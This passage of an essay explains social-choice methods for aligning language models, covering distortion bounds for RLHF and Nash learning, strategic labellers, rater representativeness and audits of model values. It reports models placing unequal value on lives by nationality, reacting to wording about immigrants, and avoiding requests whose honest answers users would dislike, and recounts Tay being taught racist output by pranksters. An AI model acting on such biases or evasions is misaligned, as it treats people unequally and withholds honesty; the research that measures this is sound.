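One method, the maximal lottery, reaches this limit. It assigns each option a probability so that if we draw an option from the lottery and ask a randomly chosen person to compare it with any other option, the person prefers the drawn option at least half the time.

In the three-way cycle, the maximal lottery picks each temperature with probability one third. Against warm, it ties when it picks warm, loses by two to one when it picks mild, and wins by two to one when it picks cool. The loss and the win cancel out, and the same holds against mild and cool. When the majorities differ in size, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If warm beats mild by 80 to 20, while mild beats cool and cool beats warm by 60 to 40 each, the probabilities are 20 per cent for warm, 20 for mild and 60 for cool.

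If one option beats every other by a majority, a maximal lottery always chooses it. In the original house, where everyone votes by their ranking, that option is warm. So the lottery resolves cycles without favouring anyone arbitrarily, but it doesn't give Chloe a turn when she is simply outvoted. Adding exact copies of an option doesn't change the total probability that the option and its copies get, but Halpern and colleagues note that copies that differ even slightly can change the lottery.

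Nash learning from human feedback applies the idea to language models. Developers train a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, without scoring either answer separately. The language model then plays a game against versions of itself, in which the preferred answer wins. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can improve its chances of winning by changing how it answers. For a single prompt, with a fixed list of answers and no penalty for drifting from the starting model, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery.

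Gölz and colleagues prove the distortion bound for this method in a few lines. Let U be average utility and ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η.

1. Because the curve σ is steepest in the middle and flattens out, the share of choices that favour a over b is at most ½ + η × (U(a)/4 − ℓ × U(b)).
2. Let a be a draw from the maximal lottery and b the option with the highest average utility. The lottery wins at least half the time, so U(lottery)/4 − ℓ × U(best) can't be negative.
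3. Therefore U(best)/U(lottery) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals η/(4σ(η) − 2).

RLHF without a penalty for drift always chooses the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues had to use step 1 twice to analyse it, and they found that its distortion lies between about η and the square of the Nash bound, which is of order η². *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) has since lowered the upper limit to twice the Nash bound, or about η for large η. At η = 4.6, Nash learning therefore has a distortion of 2.34, and RLHF has a distortion of at most about 4.7. The same paper gives the same upper limit for the Copeland rule.

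The two methods can disagree in the shared house. Suppose Chloe has twice as much at stake as the others, so that her utilities run from 0 to 1 while Ana's and Ben's are 0.5, 0.3 and 0. Mild then has the highest total, at 1.1, compared with 1 each for warm and cool.

| η | Warm's average win rate | Mild's average win rate | Mild's win rate against warm | RLHF chooses | Nash learning chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
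| 1 | 49.9% | 50.8% | 50.8% | mild | mild |
| 3 | 52.6% | 52.2% | 50.9% | warm | mild |
| 5 | 56.5% | 52.9% | 48.7% | warm | warm |

At η = 1, choices are noisy and win rates follow average utilities closely, so both methods select the best option. At η = 3, most people prefer mild to warm in a direct comparison, but warm has the higher average win rate because it beats cool more easily. At η = 5, the housemates almost always choose the option they rank higher, and both methods select the option Ana and Ben prefer.

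### Staying close to the starting model

In practice, developers penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. Nash learning keeps its guarantee when they do, measured against the best model that drifts no further. RLHF does not. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion can then grow exponentially with η, using an example with three answers:

- 97 per cent of people value answer A at 0.2, answer B at 0 and answer C at 1.
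- The other 3 per cent value B at 1 and the rest at 0.
- Nearly all the comparisons involve C, but the starting model almost never produces C, and the penalty keeps it that way.

The choice is therefore between A and B. At η = 5, A wins 3.2 per cent of its comparisons with C and B wins 3.6 per cent, because the minority picks B almost every time. The reward model scores B higher, so the language model learns to produce B. B's average utility is 0.03, while A's is 0.19, more than six times as much. At η = 10, if A is worth 0.1 to the majority and the minority is 0.02 per cent of the population, the ratio is about 500. If developers can also choose which pairs of answers to compare, the distortion has no upper limit.

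These examples depend on a large mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the model gives. Developers can reduce the mismatch by asking people to compare answers from the model they are training. Gölz and colleagues leave open how well RLHF does when the two match exactly, so their result is a reason to check where comparisons come from, but it isn't evidence that existing chatbots lose this much welfare.

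The same mathematics applies to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and the site ranks the models with a Bradley–Terry fit. New and highly ranked models appear in more comparisons, and Gölz and colleagues warn that the ranking can be very sensitive to how the site chooses which models to compare.

### What the bounds assume

The theorems cover one prompt at a time and, in their simplest form, assume unlimited comparisons. A real reward model has to generalise from a few comparisons on some prompts to millions of other prompts, which may cause larger errors than the choice between Borda and a lottery. The bounds are also for the worst possible population, so Nash learning's better guarantee doesn't mean it gives better results for the people who actually use a system. Even the best guarantee is about average utility, which can be high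 while some people do very badly.

Distortion also depends on comparing different people's utilities, which RLHF seems to avoid. Averaging utilities between 0 and 1 is meaningful only if Ana's 0.5 and Chloe's 0.5 are equally good. Using the same η for everyone also assumes that equal differences in utility make people choose equally consistently. This assumption raises the same problem as counting noticeable differences.

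Because distortion is a ratio, it also depends on where the zero of the utility scale is set. In the example where warm and cool each won half the comparisons, cool had a total utility of 1 and warm 0.43, a ratio of 2.3. If we add 1 to each housemate's utility for both temperatures, nobody's choices change, but the totals become 4 and 3.43 and the ratio falls to 1.17. How serious the loss from choosing warm looks therefore depends on how good life in the house is at its worst, which we can't learn from comparisons between temperatures.

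## Collecting preferences: from whom, how much and how honestly

Developers could recover some of what comparisons leave out by asking better questions. But the answers help only if they are honest and come from people who resemble those the system will serve.

### How much to ask

Suppose two houses have four people each, and each person chooses many times between warm and cool, following the usual formula for noisy choices. A person's gain from warm is then the difference in utility between warm and cool that would produce their choices.

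| | Chance of choosing warm | Each person's gain from warm |
|---|---|---|
| First house, all four people | 60% | 0.41 |
| Second house, three people | 79.7% | 1.37 |
| Second house, the fourth person | 1% | −4.60 |

Warm wins 60 per cent of the comparisons in both houses. In the first house, warming adds 1.62 to total utility. In the second, it subtracts 0.50, because the fourth person loses more than the other three gain combined. A developer who sees only the pooled votes can't tell the two houses apart. Halpern and colleagues point out that such pairs of populations exist for any formula linking utility to choice, unless the formula is linear.

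The fourth person's record would stand out if the developer knew who made each choice, but large datasets are often anonymous or contain only a few comparisons per person. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that without this information, no method that minimises an average loss can reliably estimate how much people's gains differ. Forcing people to choose can also hide indifference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when an observed split reflects lasting differences between people and when it comes from people who had no preference but had to choose.

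Asking each person a second question helps a great deal. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. A developer who can choose which answers to compare then needs only one comparison per person to work out the average weights across people, which are enough to find the answer with the highest total utility. But one comparison per person doesn't show how much people disagree.

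Imagine a population in which half the people want long answers, half want short ones, and nobody cares about tone. In another population, half want a formal tone, half want an informal one, and nobody cares about length. A developer asks two questions:

1. Do you prefer a long formal answer or a short informal one?
2. Do you prefer a long informal answer or a short formal one?

Each question splits both populations evenly. But when each person answers both questions, people in the first population pick the long answer twice or the short answer twice, while people in the second pick one of each. A builder who gives priority to the worse off needs to tell these populations apart, because a long answer in a neutral tone would displease half of the first and nobody in the second. Ge and colleagues prove that, with enough people, asking each person for two comparisons reveals the whole distribution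 of preferences. Asking each person a single question about whether one answer is much better than another also reveals it, for almost any definition of "much".

These results rest on the strong assumption that everyone's utilities are on the same scale before the first question. Ge and colleagues set this scale by giving each person's weights, drawn as an arrow, the same length. This is why one comparison per person can identify the best total here but not in the case of the two houses. The question about "much better" also assumes that those words mean the same gap in utility for everyone.

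Developers could also ask people to pick the best of three answers. Suppose a warm, a mild and a cool answer each win half of their comparisons with the others. People who like the warm answer may nearly always like the mild one about equally well, or their tastes for the three may be unrelated. In a choice among all three, the cool answer would get about half the votes in the first case and a third in the second. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove that pairwise choices can't show which tastes go together and that best-of-three choices can, if utilities follow a normal distribution with a fixed overall scale. Knowing this would help a developer recognise near-copies and predict from one choice what else a person will like.

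How long people take to decide may be the easiest extra information to collect. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard psychological model in which evidence for two options builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold. A stronger preference makes the evidence build faster. If all four people in the second house have the same threshold, the one who hates warmth will decide in about half the time the others take.

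Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time so that the weighted choices average out to the population's average gain. This works even if each person is anonymous and chooses only once, and developers can estimate the threshold from the same data. They tested the method on simulated choices and on people's real choices between earlier and later payments. It did as well as a version given the threshold in advance, while the error in estimates from choices alone stopped shrinking at a fixed level.

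The method depends on everyone having the same threshold. If Chloe's threshold is twice as high and her preference half as strong, she will make each choice with the same probability but take four times as long. A developer who sees slow answers can't easily tell whether she cares less or is more careful. Standard datasets for training language models don't yet include response times, though recording them would cost almost nothing.

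### When lying pays

If Chloe knew that quick answers counted for more, she could click faster. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that such temptations are almost unavoidable. When a rule picks one winner from people's rankings and at least three options can win, someone can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their ranking, unless the rule always follows the same person's ranking.

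The Borda rule has no dictator, so somebody must sometimes gain by lying. With honest rankings in the original shared house, warm gets 4 points, mild 3 and cool 2. If Chloe falsely ranks mild first and cool second, warm and mild tie at 4. If ties go to the milder setting, mild wins, so Chloe gets her second choice instead of her last, and total utility falls from 2 to 1.7. Ana and Ben can retaliate by ranking cool above mild, and warm then wins with 4 points to cool's 3. But if Chloe then ranks the options honestly again, warm and cool tie at 4, and Ana and Ben may get their last choice.

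Ordinary reward fitting follows the Borda rule, so raters can also have opportunities to gain by lying. Chloe's lie works because she knows how Ana and Ben will vote. A contractor who labels answers for an afternoon seldom knows what other raters will say and may not care how the model turns out. A political campaign, or a company whose products the model discusses, would have more reason to lie. Fickinger and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from its users' messages, and pranksters taught it to make racist comments in less than a day by sending it many extreme messages.

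### Making people live with their answers

Fickinger and colleagues applied Gibbard's results to robots that learn by watching people. Some of these robots try to match the average of the behaviour they have seen. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each set a thermostat to their favourite temperature, 22, 21 and 17 degrees, and the system adopts the average, 20. If Chloe chooses 8 instead, the average becomes exactly 17. She can calculate this choice by multiplying her favourite temperature by the number of people and subtracting the sum of the others' choices, which gives 3 × 17 − 43 = 8. Fickinger and colleagues used a version of this formula to quickly compute misleading routes for people demonstrating a task on a small grid.

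But to tell this lie, Chloe has to sit in a house at 8 degrees. Fickinger and colleagues show that people do best by being honest if they care enough about the results of their own demonstrations. Suppose utilities are whole numbers from 0 to M, and a person's own turn counts more than M times as much as what the robot does later. Any lie then loses her more than M on her own turn, and the most she can gain from the robot is M.

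Smaller stakes also reduce the incentive to lie. When three people each vote for one of three options and the most popular wins, a third of all possible preferences give a person some reason to lie. If people also receive the option they vote for during a trial that matters as much as the final result, the share falls to a ninth.

This is a good reason to learn from what people do in their own lives, where they bear the consequences of pretending. There is less protection against pretending when people rate a chatbot's answers, because raters don't have to use the answers they pick, and a model may serve millions of people for months after the raters have finished.

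### What honesty costs

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who want to influence the final model. In a simple case, one labeller cares only about humour and another only about detail. Answer A scores ½ on both, while B scores ¾ on humour and 0 on detail.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total if both are honest | **1** | ¾ | A |
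| Reported total if the first labeller claims to dislike detail | ½ | **¾** | B |

The lie raises the first labeller's utility from ½ to ¾ and lowers the true total from 1 to ¾. With more labellers, a single liar can do much more damage under one existing training method by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labellers, any method that removes every incentive to lie achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. Gibbard's results imply that such a method must follow one person, choose between two fixed options, or choose at random among methods of these two kinds.

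Suppose each of 100 people values a different answer at 1, a shared second choice at 0.99, and everything else at 0. The second choice would give them a total of 99, but drawing one person at random and following her preference gives a total of 1. The loss is usually much smaller. In the shared house, a random draw gives an expected total of about 1.67, compared with 2 for warm, and Chloe gets her favourite a third of the time.

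Using medians instead of averages partly solves this problem. The median of 22, 21 and 17 is 21, and it stays at 21 if Chloe sets the thermostat to 8. She could move it only by choosing a temperature above 21, which would make the house even warmer. Kleine Buening and colleagues fit a separate reward model to each labeller and take the median weight for each feature. They then choose the policy that does best under cautious assumptions about the errors in those estimates. The most a labeller can gain by lying shrinks towards zero as each person supplies more comparisons.

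This requires developers to know who made each comparison and to be able to adjust each feature of the model's answers independently. Their method also approaches the highest total welfare as the number of labellers grows, but only because the median in their model approaches the average. The two can differ widely when a minority feels strongly. If 60 per cent of people value a feature at 0.1 and the rest value it at −1, the median is 0.1 and the average is −0.34. Using the median protects against Chloe's exaggeration because it leaves out how strongly she feels, even when she reports this truthfully.

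*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) continues the search for rules that reward honesty. It studies letting a randomly drawn person decide and voting separately on each issue. Separate votes on the length and tone of a response give people no reason to lie if their view of one doesn't depend on the other. But they also prevent a group that cares mostly about length from giving way on tone in exchange for getting its way on length.

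Economists have long known how to make honest reporting in each person's financial interest, by charging people for the loss that their reports impose on others. Such charges are awkward to collect from millions of users and easier for the rich to afford. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) instead adjusts the weight given to each worker's feedback over time. A platform that does this needs a way to judge whose feedback is good. If it uses agreement with other workers, honest people with unusual tastes will lose influence along with the liars.

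### Whom to ask

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the labellers represent the public, but developers have often used whoever they could hire. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained an early instruction-following model. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and usually had only one of them judge each comparison. They acknowledged that this group didn't represent everyone who would use the model.

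The make-up of such a group works as a set of weights. Suppose two thirds of a town share Ana's tastes and one third share Chloe's, but each group supplies half of the comparisons. Each person in Chloe's group then supplies twice as many comparisons on average, so w is 2. If developers could recover everyone's utilities and add them up with this weight, they would choose mild, although warm would be best for the town as a whole. People like Chloe may supply more comparisons because they have more free time or live where the pay is attractive.

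Developers can correct the imbalance by giving more weight to comparisons from under-represented groups. To do this, they have to record who the raters are, decide which characteristics matter, and find at least some raters from every group. Reweighting also assumes that, for example, older people who do online rating work have the same preferences as older people who don't. Instructions can matter as much as recruitment. If a company tells raters to prefer cautious answers, even a representative group will pass on the company's preference for caution.

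*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' answers to opinion polls with those of American demographic groups. Models trained with human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, educated and well-paid people, and poorly reflected those of people over 65. Raters may have passed their views on to the models, but instructions and other training data could also explain the result. The models tested are now several generations old.

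### Asking the public

Some organisations have asked larger and more varied groups what models should do. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. About 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, sex, income and region, used the online platform Polis to vote on short statements about how an AI should behave and to add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

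Polis sorts people into groups with similar voting records. The organisers then favoured statements with support in every group, scoring each statement by multiplying the shares of the groups that agreed with it. Suppose a large group contains 80 per cent of the people and a small one contains the rest. If 90 per cent of the large group and 40 per cent of the small one agree with a statement, it has 80 per cent support overall but scores only 0.36. A statement with 65 per cent support in both groups scores 0.42 and ranks higher. Like the product of utilities, this rule protects a minority from being outvoted.

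The researchers turned the successful statements into principles and trained a model on them. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own list. The new model showed less social bias in tests than a model trained on Anthropic's list, and was about as good at language and mathematics.

The rule also dropped many of the questions people most needed to settle. Statements that put individual liberty above the common good, or the reverse, divided the groups and didn't make the final list. Under a similar process, the people in the shared house would agree that the boiler should be safe but leave the temperature unsettled. Principles that everyone accepts can still conflict in a particular case, and Halpern and colleagues note that somebody must then use discretion.

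For *Collective Alignment*, OpenAI (2025) surveyed more than 1,000 people in several countries about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. They ranked possible answers to contested questions and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with what the document implied, found that the two mostly agreed, and revised parts of the document where they didn't. Its staff decided which disagreements justified a change.

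The largest effort to record strength of feeling was *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, for which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples meant to represent Britain and the United States. Participants talked to 21 language models and rated the answers from 1 to 100. The researchers published the ratings without combining them into one objective, and showed that the choice of participants affects which models appear best. A 2026 follow-up, PRISM-X, studied fine-tuning models for individual users.

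| Exercise | What people gave | How organisers combined it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Agreement or disagreement | Support across opinion groups | Principles for an experimental model |
| OpenAI's survey | Rankings and reasons | Staff reviewed disagreements | Parts of the Model Spec |
| PRISM | Ratings from 1 to 100 | No single rule | No deployed model |

Only PRISM asked people to rate each answer on a fine scale, and even there one person's 80 may mean the same as another's 60. Agreement votes are weaker evidence, because someone who mildly likes a principle and someone whose safety depends on it each cast one vote. Organisers could give every participant 100 points to divide among the statements, which would show what matters most to each person while keeping their total influence equal. But participants would have a reason to save their points for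 close contests and give none to principles they expect to pass anyway.

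## Testing an aggregate objective and repairing what fails

Even if developers collect people's preferences carefully, the system they train may combine them in a way nobody intended. A reviewer can check for this by giving the system choices in which one person gains and another loses, and finding where its answer changes. Suppose the housemates have agreed to measure their stakes in lost sleep, and Ana and Ben each lose 10 minutes in a cool house. The reviewer describes a series of nights on which Chloe would lose 5 minutes in a warm house, then 10, then 15, and so on. If the system chooses warm until Chloe's loss passes 20 minutes, it gives everyone's minutes equal weight. If it switches at 10, it counts Chloe's minutes double, and if it switches at 40, it counts them at half.

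A language model's answers vary between attempts, so the reviewer would ask each question many times and look for the loss at which the model picks warm half the time. The resulting weight summarises the model's choices in those cases, but it may not hold with different wording or with stakes other than sleep.

### Comparing rules on real choices

Reviewers can also work out what different rules would do with the same people's preferences. In August 2026, Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues did this for four sets of real choices in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. Their method has four steps:

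1. Describe each option by its features, such as the years of life a patient would gain from a kidney.
2. Fit a separate set of weights on those features to each person's own choices.
3. For a given rule, work out how often the system would choose each option in every pair, and how much of each feature it would deliver compared with tossing a coin.
4. Multiply those amounts by a person's weights and add them up. This gives her welfare relative to the coin toss.

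If warm and cool are the only options in the shared house, a coin toss gives an expected total welfare of 1.5. Always choosing warm gives 2, a gain of 0.5 over the coin toss. Following a randomly drawn housemate gives about 1.67, a gain of 0.17, so it loses two thirds of the possible gain. The table shows the same kind of loss for the real data, relative to the rule that maximises total welfare.

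| Choices between | Who chose | Welfare lost by following a random person | Accuracy in predicting new choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | Survey respondents, about 400 choices each | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Language-model responses | 2,387 annotators from five countries | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Recipients of donated food | 19 people involved with a food charity, 45 choices each | 31.0% | 79.5% |
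| Groups of characters in trolley problems | Participants in an online experiment, 100 to 500 choices each | 41.8% | 60.1% |

The loss is larger where majorities on individual questions are narrower. Results also differ widely between people, which these averages don't show. For language-model responses, some annotators fared worse than they would have with a coin toss under the rule that maximises total welfare, the random-person rule and RLHF.

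Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled RLHF has the same effect on welfare as answering each question by drawing a rater at random and following that rater's choice. The proof assumes that the system faces the same mix of questions as in training and chooses with the probabilities fitted to the data. The equivalence would no longer hold if the system were optimised more strongly for the reward.

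The percentages measure how well a system satisfies the people who answered the questions. The respondents in the kidney survey were not the patients, so a loss of 15.7 per cent does not directly measure anyone's health. The scale also gives less weight to people who chose less consistently.

The trolley result is the least reliable. The fitted preferences had a log loss (a standard measure of prediction error) of 1.005 on new choices, worse than the 0.693 from always predicting 50 per cent. Errors of that size probably make people seem to disagree more than they do, which would exaggerate the loss from aggregating their preferences.

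### Exchange rates between lives

A language model may place implied weights on lives even if nobody trained it to. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues gave 23 models pairs of outcomes, each in both orders, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They then fitted utilities to the answers. The largest models' preferences were fairly coherent, with less than a 1 per cent chance that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle.

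To compare lives, the researchers varied the number of people saved, N, and fitted a curve of the form a × ln(N) + b for each country. If a is the same for two countries, one life in the first is worth e^((b₁ − b₂)/a) lives in the second. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life.

A model that hardly responds to the number of people saved can have an extreme exchange rate between nationalities while only slightly favouring one of them. A rate of ten to one requires a gap of 2.3 between the two values of b when a is 1, but a gap of only 0.23 when a is 0.1.

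The rates also depend heavily on wording. A critic reran the experiment with the released code and got about 6.2 American lives to one Japanese life. When the question also stated that the people in the other option would die, the rate fell to 1.7. The original question may have led the model to compare two pieces of good news instead of deciding whom to save. When researchers allowed a neutral answer, GPT-4o consistently valued lives equally regardless of nationality. Letting models reason before answering also brings the rates much closer to one to one.

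A later test of newer models found large gaps in most of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated "undocumented immigrants" above every other category of immigrant and "illegal aliens" near the bottom. The two phrases can describe the same people, so the model seems to have been reacting at least partly to the words.

A defender could fairly reply that differently worded questions describe different situations, so the answers needn't match. But then we can't infer from the original rate what GPT-4o would do if it could save only one group. The quick, forced answers would still matter if a developer relied on such answers, for example by having a model sort applications with one-word judgements.

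The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* applies the approach to models released in 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The models choose between pairs of people, companies or countries after giving a brief reason, with their longer reasoning turned off, and the Center excludes refusals from the count. Questions such as which of two people a model trusts more can reveal favouritism, but they can't be used to calculate an exchange rate because they don't vary what each side stands to gain or lose.

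Other tests give mixed evidence about how much wording matters. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) examined how much money models would accept for an inconvenience to their user. Switching from English to another language usually raised the amount, sometimes by up to a hundredfold. *EconEvals* (2025) tested a much milder change than translation, varying only the names of the people involved. The wording had no significant effect on implied interest rates, and the choice of model explained 97.9 per cent of their variation.

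### Values inferred from decisions

An auditor can also work backwards from a model's decisions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this with simplified medical cases. They asked models how likely it was that a patient had a particular condition and, separately, whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

Together, the two answers show how a model weighs errors. If missing an illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, and deferring is not an option, a consistent decision-maker diagnoses illness whenever its probability is above 20 per cent. One who waits until the probability is above 50 per cent treats the two errors as equally bad. Only the ratio matters, because making both errors twice as bad would not change any decision.

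When the researchers asked the models directly about these costs, the answers matched only 24 to 60 per cent of the models' decisions. Costs fitted to the decisions matched 61 to 82 per cent. The fitted costs had an advantage because the researchers chose them to match those decisions, but it was probably small because there were so few costs to adjust. Telling a model which costs to use usually moved its decisions in the right direction, though sometimes too little, too far or the wrong way. A builder therefore can't rely on a system's instructions, or its own description of its behaviour, to establish that it weighs people equally.

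The study compares kinds of error, but a reviewer could adapt its method to compare people. Suppose the system estimates a 30 per cent chance that Chloe will lose 60 minutes of sleep if the house is warm, an expected loss of 18 minutes. If the house is cool, Ana and Ben will certainly lose 20 minutes between them. If the system keeps the house cool, it gives extra weight either to Chloe's minutes or to large losses. The reviewer could separate these explanations by replacing Chloe's risk with a certain loss of 18 minutes.

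Suleymanov's test of whose preferences an agent follows models the agent's choices as a mixture of two rules, one for the human's preferences and one for the agent's own. Each rule gives every option a number and chooses it with probability proportional to that number. Suppose the human's numbers for warm, mild and cool are 6, 3 and 1, the agent's are 1, 3 and 6, and each rule applies half the time. The agent picks warm 35 per cent of the time and mild 30 per cent. Without cool, it picks warm 46 per cent of the time and mild 54 per cent. If the agent followed a single rule of this kind, removing cool would not change the ratio of warm to mild.

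Suleymanov proves that, except in special cases, the agent's choices alone can reveal how similar the two sets of preferences are. The result is harder to interpret when the agent has several principals, because an agent that followed Ana half the time and Chloe the other half would produce the same kind of pattern without having any preferences of its own.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models perform the tasks they chose, so that the choices had consequences. The models preferred well-written questions and avoided those whose honest answers the person asking would not welcome. These preferences are about tasks, but they could lead an agent to favor some people over others if it decided whose request to handle first.

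Before inferring a weight from a model's choices, an auditor should check that the choices are consistent. In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2024) gave ethical scenarios to about forty models. At least one model from each provider behaved almost as if it were maximising a stable utility function. But a model can rank options without cycles and still put inconsistent values on them. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that the dollar values implied by six models' answers varied with the type of question.

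*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) offers six consistency tests, including one for independence of irrelevant alternatives. For choices made partly at random, this means that adding a third option shouldn't change the relative odds of choosing the first two. Arrow's condition of the same name is a different requirement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such test results vary with the prompt, the subject and the model version, so an auditor has to repeat the tests after each update.

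### Five checks for a reviewer

A reviewer who can retrain the system, or a small copy of it, can run more direct checks.

| Check | What the reviewer does | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous pair | Finds two answers that every rater ranks the same way | The worse answer gets the higher score, or the trained system still gives it more often |
| Near-duplicate | Adds paraphrases of one answer to the comparisons | Two other answers change places |
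| Rescaled person | Triples one person's scores | The decision changes although the builder says that scale doesn't matter |
| Changed weight | Counts one group's data more heavily | The result moves away from what that group wants |
| Changed annotator pool | Trains on different raters | The result changes more than it does between random halves of the same pool |

Even if a reward model passes the first check, the final system can fail it. Halpern and colleagues stress that the trained system's behaviour is what matters in the end. Suppose everyone prefers answer A to answer B, and the reward model scores A half a point higher, but the starting model gives B nine times as often as A. With k = 1 in the formula for the trained model, training multiplies the odds of A by e^0.5, or about 1.65, so the system still gives B about 85 per cent of the time.

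For the near-duplicate check, the reviewer should also total how often the system gives any version of the copied answer. If that total rises, the system is treating extra paraphrases as extra support.

The interpretation of the rescaling check depends on the builder's method. If the builder sets everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1, tripling Chloe's raw scores should change nothing. If the builder adds raw scores, tripling hers should switch the house from warm to cool, and the builder has to explain why the original scores were comparable. Pooled RLHF has no separate scores for Chloe to triple, so the reviewer can simulate raters who share her ranking but choose more consistently, and see how much influence they gain.

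If a system maximises a weighted total, giving Chloe more weight can never make her worse off. In the original house, the choice should change from warm to mild when her weight reaches 1.6 and from mild to cool at 2.4. A direct jump from warm to cool suggests that the system uses only rankings, as a weighted Borda rule does. The reviewer should also report when a small, plausible change in weight would reverse the decision, even if the system is working as designed.

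The last check needs a baseline, because results vary by chance. Wojtowicz and colleagues split each person's answers into two random halves and used each half to estimate how much each person's participation helps or harms every other person. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.90 for kidney choices, 0.39 for language-model responses and 0.08 for trolley problems. A reviewer could say with some confidence whose data harms whom when the data resembles the kidney choices, but would be close to guessing with the trolley data. Recruiting more raters reduces this kind of error but doesn't correct a pool that leaves out part of the public.

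### Repairs for deep disagreement

Developers can fix some failures by improving the reward model's fit or by weighting near-duplicates. Neither fix helps when the reward model is accurate and people want incompatible things.

One response is to train a separate reward model for each person or group, so that Chloe's preferences aren't averaged with everyone else's. The builder then needs a rule for combining the models. MaxMin-RLHF, a method from 2024, favours the group that does worst, so in the house it would choose mild. But comparisons determine only the differences between a reward model's scores. Adding 1 to all of Chloe's scores would fit her comparisons equally well but, as with maximin earlier, would change the choice to warm. The builder also has to decide which groups get a model.

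A record of who made each choice also lets developers adjust how much each person's choices count on each question. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their setting, ordinary RLHF can reproduce any weighted average of people's preferences with this adjustment. Changing the mix of questions can't achieve this if everyone's choices count equally. The technique doesn't help developers decide which weighted average to aim for.

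In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Halpern, Micha and colleagues propose training a set of reward models that disagree as often as people do. If two thirds of people prefer a warm answer to a cool one, about two thirds of the models should too, and the same goes for every other pair of answers. This doesn't require knowing who made each choice, but it can miss which preferences go together. One population described earlier is split over long and short answers, and another is split over formal and informal answers. If we count people with no preference as half for each side, every pair of answers splits both populations evenly, so a set of models that matches one population also matches the other.

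The system in the shared house also has to choose one temperature based on the set of models. If it follows a randomly drawn model each day, the average total utility is again 1.67, and Chloe's average is 0.33. Keeping the house mild every day would give her 0.5 and a total of 1.7. The random draw matches the real split of opinion and gives Chloe a turn, but the mild compromise is better for her and slightly better in total.

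A system that answers questions can present several views instead of choosing one. This could preserve opinions that ordinary RLHF tends to lose, since, as Halpern and colleagues note, the Borda rule can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. But somebody still has to decide which views to include and in what order. A rule that includes every view with at least 10 per cent support, for example, leaves out a view held by 5 per cent. Presenting several options also doesn't work when the system must choose only one, such as which patient receives a kidney.

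Personalisation gives each user the answers that suit them, much as separate thermostats let each person heat their own bedroom. The weight w on Chloe's utility still matters, though, because heat passes through the walls. Suppose warm rooms on either side reduce her utility from 1 to 0.5, and mild rooms reduce it to 0.75. Heating Ana's and Ben's rooms fully gives a total of 2 + 0.5w, and keeping them mild gives 1.2 + 0.75w, so full heating is better if w is below 3.2. With one thermostat, warm was better than mild only if w was below 1.6. Separate thermostats reduce the conflict, so the choice of w matters less, but a large enough w still favours mild rooms.

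Personal assistants have similar effects on people outside the conversation. Learning how Ana likes her emails written mostly affects Ana, but booking her the last appointment at a clinic also affects anyone else who needed it, as Robbie's loyalty to Harriet affected the passengers on the delayed plane. New users also have no history to learn from, so an assistant starts with defaults based on other people's preferences.

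Fixed limits can protect a minority directly. Wojtowicz and colleagues study a rule that maximises total welfare provided nobody falls below a chosen floor. Suppose nobody in the house may do worse than under a coin toss between warm and cool, which gives everyone an expected utility of 0.5. A warm house breaks the rule because it leaves Chloe with 0, while a mild one satisfies it with 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. This floor has the same effect as giving Chloe a weight between 1.6 and 2.4, but the builder must choose a floor instead of a weight.

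A floor can also lower average welfare. If mild weren't available, the only way to satisfy everyone's floor would be to toss the coin, and the system would do no good. In the data on language-model responses, raising the floor lowered average welfare, mostly because of a few people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's.

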